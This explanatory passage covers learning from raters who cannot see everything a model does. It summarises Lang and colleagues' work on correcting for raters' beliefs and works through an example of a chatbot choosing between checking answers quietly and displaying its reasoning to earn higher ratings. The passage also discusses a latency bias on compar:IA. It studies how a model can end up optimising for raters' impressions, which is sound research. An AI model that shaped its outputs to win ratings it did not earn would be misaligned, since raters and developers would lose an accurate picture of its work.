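If a rater's mistakes are predictable, the developer can correct for them during training. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters, giving the training program an exact description of the raters' beliefs. Ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour in all four test cases, while training that accounted for the raters' beliefs produced the best behaviour in three. In one of those three, the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the best behaviour, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

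The chatbot example shows how the correction works. Suppose the developer knows that the suspicious rater believes only 20% of plain answers have been checked. The developer also knows, from answers labelled as unchecked, that the rater values these at 1. Plain answers without a label get an average rating of 2. If v is the value of a checked answer, then

2 = 0.2v + 0.8 × 1

so v is 6. A quiet check succeeds 80% of the time and is worth 4.8, more than the 4 points for visible thinking, and the chatbot can learn to check quietly without any change in the ratings.

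This calculation depends on the labelled answers. Without them, the same rating of 2 could come from a rater who values checked answers at 10 and unchecked ones at 0, or from one who values both at 2. Collecting more ratings of plain answers would never show which is right.

The developer's estimate of the rater's trust also has to be accurate. If the developer puts it at 30% instead of 20%, v comes out at about 4.3 and a quiet check seems worth only 3.5, so the chatbot keeps displaying its thinking. Any estimate above 25% has this effect. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided the ratings leave no ambiguity. But when two options are close in value, a small error can still reverse the choice.

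Real raters' beliefs are harder to know than those of simulated raters. They differ from person to person and may change with experience. After a pilot with one participant, Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021) suspected that early encounters affect later trust (*Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*). A developer could ask raters how likely they think it is that the agent checked an answer, then compare their replies with the agent's records.

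Some errors are easier to prevent than to model. Chen and colleagues estimated that, on compar:IA, appearing instantly lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points compared with other answers to the same question. The site could try to correct the results for this effect, but its size may vary with the question and the reader. Showing the old answers at the same pace as the new ones would be simpler.
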